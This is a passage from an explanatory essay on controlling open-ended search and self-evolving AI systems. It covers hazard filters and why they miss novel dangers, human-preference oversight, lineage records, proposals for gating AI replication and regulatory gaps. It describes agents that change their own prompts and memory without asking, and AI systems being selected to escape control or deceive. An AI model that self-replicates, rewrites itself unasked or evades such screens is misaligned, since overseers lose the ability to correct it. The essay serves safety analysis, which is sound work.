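A designer can define a region of acceptable candidates and reward novelty only inside it. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes using this method to design spaceships for a computer game. The ships must look believable and be large enough to see. The search keeps one population of ships that meet all the requirements and another of ships that fail at least one. It breeds the acceptable ships for novelty and the unacceptable ones for being close to acceptable. Acceptable offspring of unacceptable ships join the acceptable population, and vice versa. Only acceptable ships can enter the archive.

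This makes sense for spaceships, because an ugly ship may have attractive offspring. It would be a bad way to keep a search away from poisons, because the program maintains a population of rule-breaking candidates by design and has to evaluate them to measure how badly they break the rules. Restricting what enters the archive affects which candidates count as discoveries, but it doesn't prevent the search from making the others.

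The same distinction matters for a real robot. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot teach itself many ways to walk during five hours of physical practice. Because falls can damage the robot, they defined safe states as those in which it was upright. The program stored features of the robot's movement in its repertoire only when they came from safe states, and it sampled new skills to practise from that repertoire. It also trained the robot to keep the predicted penalty for unsafe states at or below zero. These restrictions made later falls less likely but did not rule out the first ones. The program still recorded everything, including falls, because it needed the data to learn how the robot moves.

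In these methods, a person has to set the limits on the search by hand. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) uses a general-purpose AI model to help. With earlier methods, a simulated cheetah learned to roll in all directions, since rolling is an easy way to produce diverse behavior. Yang uses the model to derive a score for how well each state fits what people want, then multiplies the diversity reward by a weight based on that score. The cheetah then learned varied skills without flipping over or entering hazardous areas. *COLLIE* (2026) reports similar results for simulated robots, while searches without guidance often entered the hazardous areas.

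One measure in *COLLIE* shows why such results can't simply carry over to serious hazards. It adds a point for each good or neutral region that the robot's skills cover and subtracts a point for each bad one. A robot that covers 30 good regions and 10 bad ones therefore scores 20, the same as one that covers 20 good regions and no bad ones. This is a reasonable way to compare methods for walking robots, but if one of the bad regions contained a pathogen, no number of good regions would make up for it.

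Another way to restrict a search is a complexity budget, which limits the size of each artefact, for instance to 200 lines of code or 40 atoms, in the hope that people can understand what the search produces. Programmers who evolve code have long used size limits to control bloat, but nobody appears to have tested one as a safety measure. AlphaEvolve gave mathematicians programs of more than a thousand lines, and they might have read more of them if the programs had been shorter.

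But small things can be dangerous. Nerve agents are small molecules, and Tierra's first parasites were little more than half the length of the program they exploited. A budget can occasionally exclude a hazard. In SUBLEQ, where the shortest self-copying program that researchers managed to write was 60 bytes, a limit of 50 bytes would probably have prevented self-copying. The same limit would not have prevented it in the experiment with Z80 code, where programs copied themselves in 32 bytes. So a budget mainly reduces the work of reviewing an artefact. It works as a safety limit only if someone knows how large the smallest hazard is.

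### Letting people choose

People can also do the selecting themselves. Ecoffet and colleagues point to animal breeding as evidence that this can work on the products of an open-ended process. Breeders turned wild foxes into tame ones in only 30 generations by choosing the parents in each generation. Ecoffet and colleagues also note that "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and that cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Unlike the foxes, the toads bred without supervision after their release.

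In 2014 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley combined novelty search with a person who picked promising candidates. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the person's choices made the search more efficient, but nobody had studied whether they also made its products safer. They expected the main obstacle to be that a person can't look at millions of candidates, and suggested training a model on human preferences to do most of the choosing.

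Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, did something close to this. Their argument is that safety rules written beforehand can contain only what the designer already knows, so they can't adapt when the search comes across a danger that nobody foresaw. In their method, a person repeatedly compares two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A neural network learns from these comparisons and gives every behaviour a preference reward, which the search combines with its reward for diversity:

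total reward = diversity reward + α × preference reward

The weight α determines how much people's preferences count. Suppose a robot earns 10 for diversity and −3 for preference by carrying a glass of water on its back, and 6 and 1 by carrying it in its hands. If α is 0.5, the totals are 8.5 and 6.5, so the search favours carrying the glass on the back. If α is 2, the totals are 4 and 8, so it favours using the hands. Hussonnois and colleagues say a higher α generally gives better-aligned but less varied skills. They also built a version that learns skills for a range of weights, so the user can choose one later.

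In a simple navigation task, their method avoided the hazardous areas and still covered the safe ones well. In most of the experiments, though, a program stood in for the person, generating preferences from a correct score, usually with no limit on the number of comparisons. Real people get tired and make mistakes. The method also sets α to zero at the start of training, because the earliest behaviours are too incoherent to be worth comparing. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world it would leave a search unsupervised when its overseers knew least about it.

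An overseer that keeps learning is appealing because the search keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues argue that guidance that suits a system early on may stop working as the system and its environment develop. A learning overseer can keep up if mistakes are small and visible. For example, if a robot knocks over a vase, the person marks that behaviour down, and the search produces less of it. But the overseer can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone who might have corrected it, and it won't learn from faulty drug-dosing code if the hospital attributes the resulting deaths to the patients' illnesses.

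An overseer could try to recognise when it doesn't know enough to judge. The walking experiment by Lim and colleagues included a measure that could be used for this. Its predictive model consisted of several neural networks, and the program measured how far apart their predictions were. If three networks expect a gait to move the robot 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, the prediction is probably reliable. If they expect 0.2, 1.5 and 3 metres, the gait is unlike anything tried before. Lim and colleagues point out that a search can learn most from gaits on which the networks disagree widely, but that a robot in danger should choose gaits on which they agree.

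Disagreement among networks is also an imperfect warning, because networks trained on the same data may have the same gap in what they have learned and confidently agree on the wrong answer, as the physicists did at Castle Bravo.

### How do you recognise a hazard nobody has seen?

All the experiments above had some way to recognise the danger, whether a map, a definition of "upright" or a correct score. Open-ended search is supposed to go beyond what people already know, so its filter has to detect hazards that may not resemble any known ones.

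A filter can reject anything similar to a known hazard, which catches variations on old dangers but may miss a new one completely. It can instead work from a list of things known to be safe, which is much stricter but excludes most of what makes the search interesting. Or it can test what an artefact does, since a new poison may look nothing like the old ones and still kill cells in a dish. Testing effects works best for real novelty, but someone has to choose which effects to test, and a test on liver cells won't reveal nerve damage.

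Even measuring a filter's accuracy is difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a filter misses fewer than one hazard in 100, testers would need to show it about 300 hazards and see it catch them all. They can collect 300 known hazards, but the test would measure the filter's accuracy only on hazards of that kind. Its accuracy can also get worse during a run, because inheritance and selection may favour whatever the filter misses.

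Adding filters helps less than it appears to. Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of hazards get past both. But if 5 per cent of hazards are too new for either filter to recognise, about 5.3 per cent get past both, and a third filter built on the same knowledge could not bring that below 5 per cent. A second filter is most useful if it relies on different knowledge, for example if one compares a molecule's structure with known poisons and the other tests the molecule on cells. AIDE² did something similar by selecting rewrites using scores that the agents could not see.

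Screening also produces false alarms, which can far outnumber the real hazards when hazards are rare. Suppose that one artefact in a million is hazardous, and that a screen flags 99 per cent of hazardous artefacts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million artefacts, the screen will very probably flag the one hazard, along with about 10,000 harmless artefacts. Each flagged artefact then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the hazard. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing them all takes about 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year.

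A second, independent screen of the same quality can reduce either missed hazards or false alarms, depending on how people combine the two screens' results.

| Rule | Chance of flagging the hazard | Harmless artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 99% | About 10,000 |
| Two screens, flag if either objects | 99.99% | About 19,900 |
| Two screens, flag only if both object | 98.01% | About 100 |

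People often don't have to review every flagged artefact, even when there seem to be too many to check. A search that has produced a million artefacts can usually discard 10,000 without anyone looking at them. How much is lost depends on which ones are discarded. A screen is likely to be least sure about artefacts that are least like its past examples, so the discarded 1 per cent may include a large share of the real discoveries.

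The number of false alarms per hazard caught also depends heavily on how common hazards are. If one artefact in 1,000 is hazardous, the same screen raises only about ten false alarms per hazard caught, which a small team could handle. Screening is therefore most practical where hazards are fairly common. Where they are extremely rare and extremely harmful, controlling what the search can reach is more promising than screening its results.

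### Could this system become a lineage?

Whoever runs a search may lack the time or the incentive to do all this. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules for AI systems that evolve, and the most specific proposal comes from Rana and Singh. In July 2026 they called for an "evolvability risk assessment" to go alongside existing checks. Besides asking how capable a model is, an assessor would ask whether the system around it has five properties:

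- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Changes to things such as its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging models.
- Something selects among the versions, whether a benchmark, popularity with users or success at avoiding removal.
- It has access to an outside environment, for example through a browser, cloud computers or robots.

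Under the proposal, developers of high-impact agentic systems would have to keep lineage records showing the ancestry of every prompt, memory state, tool library, merged model and configuration. To release a system, they would also have to prevent it from acquiring cloud computing by itself or deploying itself unsupervised. They would have to run it in isolation, sign each variant so that they could revoke it, have an independent party log its riskier actions, and show that it passes shutdown tests specified in advance.

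The hospital's search has three of the five properties, because code persists, a language model varies it and an evaluator selects. Its candidates don't start copies of themselves and have no outside access during the run. Tierra has every property except outside access. OpenClaw is more worrying. Sheth and colleagues report that its users can install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking, and OpenClaw agents can already act on things such as a user's email.

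Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but they don't state how many of the properties should trigger controls or how much of each is too much. Their letter is a proposal with no data. The assessment also tests for evolving populations of agents, so it would be little help in evaluating a single faulty program that leaves the search and never copies itself.

Lineage records would be useful even for the hospital. If engineers find a fault in the 4,000th version of the dosing code, a record of each version's parents lets them find every later version that may have inherited it. Without the record, they might have to rerun the search, and Sheth and colleagues argue that small differences can send an open-ended system down a completely different path. A text file could store the parentage of the nearly 6,000 programs in Klarna's run.

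### Who would control the copying?

Müller and colleagues want to restrict the copying of AI systems. They propose gates on replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised and "absolute and complete", because weaker control selects for systems that escape it.

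*Robot Evolution* had made a similar proposal for physical robots. New robots would come only from a reproduction centre with 3D printers and automatic assembly lines. The centre could count the robots, limit how many it made each day, test each one before releasing it, and stop the whole process with a kill switch.

This is a plausible plan for robots because a robot can't easily build a factory. Software is much harder to centralise. A program needs only a computer and permission to write files, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. A rule requiring absolute control would therefore be easiest to enforce on the large companies that already keep their best models on their own servers.

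Central control would also leave some problems unsolved. Müller and colleagues concede that breeding under human control can still go wrong, and controlling reproduction does not help with a molecule or a dosing program, because neither reproduces.

### Do existing rules reach a search loop?

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, set thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. A model that is below the thresholds or has the required safeguards goes on sale, and customers can then put it into a search loop.

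The search loop can do things the model alone can't. In the Core War experiment, GPT-4.1 mini on its own wrote programs that beat very few human-written opponents, but the specialist programs evolved with its help collectively beat most of them. Companies test their models with tools and with several attempts at a task, so they would see some of this difference, but they can't test every loop a customer might build. Checking individual requests won't reveal much either, because a request to make a function faster looks equally innocent whether it is the customer's only request or one of 6,000.

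Under the European Union's AI Act, the general-purpose models subject to the strictest rules are those classed as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A hospital or drug company that only uses such a model is not its provider. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original training. A search loop that never retrains the model uses no computing for modification, so running one would not meet that threshold.

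The original provider still has to consider risks from how people use its model, so the Act applies to the loop indirectly. The Act also sets separate duties for high-risk uses, including some in medicine. But it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and that exemption would cover many experimental searches. The finished dosing code may also be an ordinary program that doesn't count as AI.

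In the United States, leading AI companies' commitments to the federal government are voluntary and apply only to the companies that made them. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is binding, but like the European rules, it is based on the amount of computing used in training, and it covers developers of the largest models. It wouldn't apply to a small company that runs a search with someone else's model.

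Rana and Singh similarly consider both the AI Act and the American framework necessary, but say that neither by itself identifies the point at which a system becomes a population of changing agents. Quillette reports that both sides of the debate on evolvable AI think discussion of AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence, which suggests that a threshold for a single model's ability is the wrong way to detect this danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to develop thresholds and procedures for AI systems that can modify themselves. It reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

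Older laws work better for some artefacts. An infusion pump is a medical device, and medical-device law covers its software no matter what wrote it. A drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, even if a search produced it. These laws control what reaches the public, not the search itself, so they apply too late to prevent harm done during the search. They also don't cover artefacts with no regulator, such as most business software.

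### Two working examples of control at release

Many DNA suppliers already run a control of this kind. Someone who designs a gene on a computer usually orders the physical DNA from a company. These suppliers compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order raises an alarm, staff can ask the customer what it is for. This makes false alarms much easier to resolve than they would be with a screen that checks only the artefact, since a university laboratory with a permit can explain its order by email.

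Screening DNA orders against a list of known hazards can miss hazards that aren't on the list, which is how AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins once got through. Screening also depends on customers having few alternatives. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory could remove the need for a supplier. Screening works as well as it does because a biological design has to be physically made before it can be used, a step that evolved software usually doesn't need.

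Software has vulnerability disclosure instead. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the program's maintainers privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. OSS-Fuzz, for example, normally makes the details of a bug public after 90 days, or sooner if the maintainers release a repair. Without a deadline, maintainers might leave the flaw alone, and attackers could find it independently.

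The disclosure rule worked without anyone having to predict which flaws the fuzzers would find. It determines who hears about a discovery first, whatever the discovery is, so it is one of the few controls that suit a search with unpredictable results. The operator of an open-ended search could adopt a similar rule by keeping the search's whole archive private until someone had reviewed it.

But disclosure only helps if someone can fix the problem. A company that discovers a new poison can't report it to a maintainer for repair, as it could with a software flaw. Ecoffet and colleagues compare such cases with biodefence, where researchers have to balance secrecy against giving communities the information they need for their safety. Thieves might want a private archive of poisons, so the company may do better to delete what it doesn't need.

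### Would the controls ruin the search?

People use open-ended search because useful discoveries often come from candidates that looked worthless. A cautious overseer who removed anything odd might also remove the candidates that lead to those discoveries, and the search would then find only what an ordinary optimiser could have found with less computation.

Some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a screen inside the search loop wrongly deletes one in 100 harmless artefacts from the archive, and a discovery has 100 ancestors. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all the ancestors survive is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the same screen checks only what leaves the system, the discovery has a 99 per cent chance of getting through. The loss may be smaller in practice, because other lineages can lead to the same discovery, but a screen inside the loop still reduces creativity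 more than an equally accurate one at the exit.

The objection therefore has less force against some controls than others. Running candidates on an isolated computer doesn't change which ones the search keeps, unless they need the outside world to work, and checks at release don't affect the search either. Limits on what the model may propose, or on what may become a parent, do narrow the search, so a sensible designer would save them for candidates that would be dangerous even inside the laboratory. It would make sense to let bad versions of dosing code breed in a simulator and be strict about what reaches the pumps, whereas a search that makes living viruses needs strict limits from the first proposal.

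There is also some evidence that safety and variety can support each other. The safe search by Lim and colleagues lost no variety, and it was safest and found the most gaits when its candidates were varied instead of bred for a single purpose. A robot near the edge of the circle needs a gait that takes it back, and it is more likely to have one if it has learned many. Hussonnois and colleagues, however, found that giving more weight to human preferences generally reduced the variety of skills. Both results come mainly from simulated robots with dangers that people had defined. Ecoffet and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether the tension between creativity and control could be resolved. No published experiment seems to have measured how many useful discoveries a safety filter prevents in an open-ended search over programs or molecules.

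Some restrictions don't exclude any useful results. For example, the drug company's search normally avoided toxic molecules, which were no use to a company looking for medicines.
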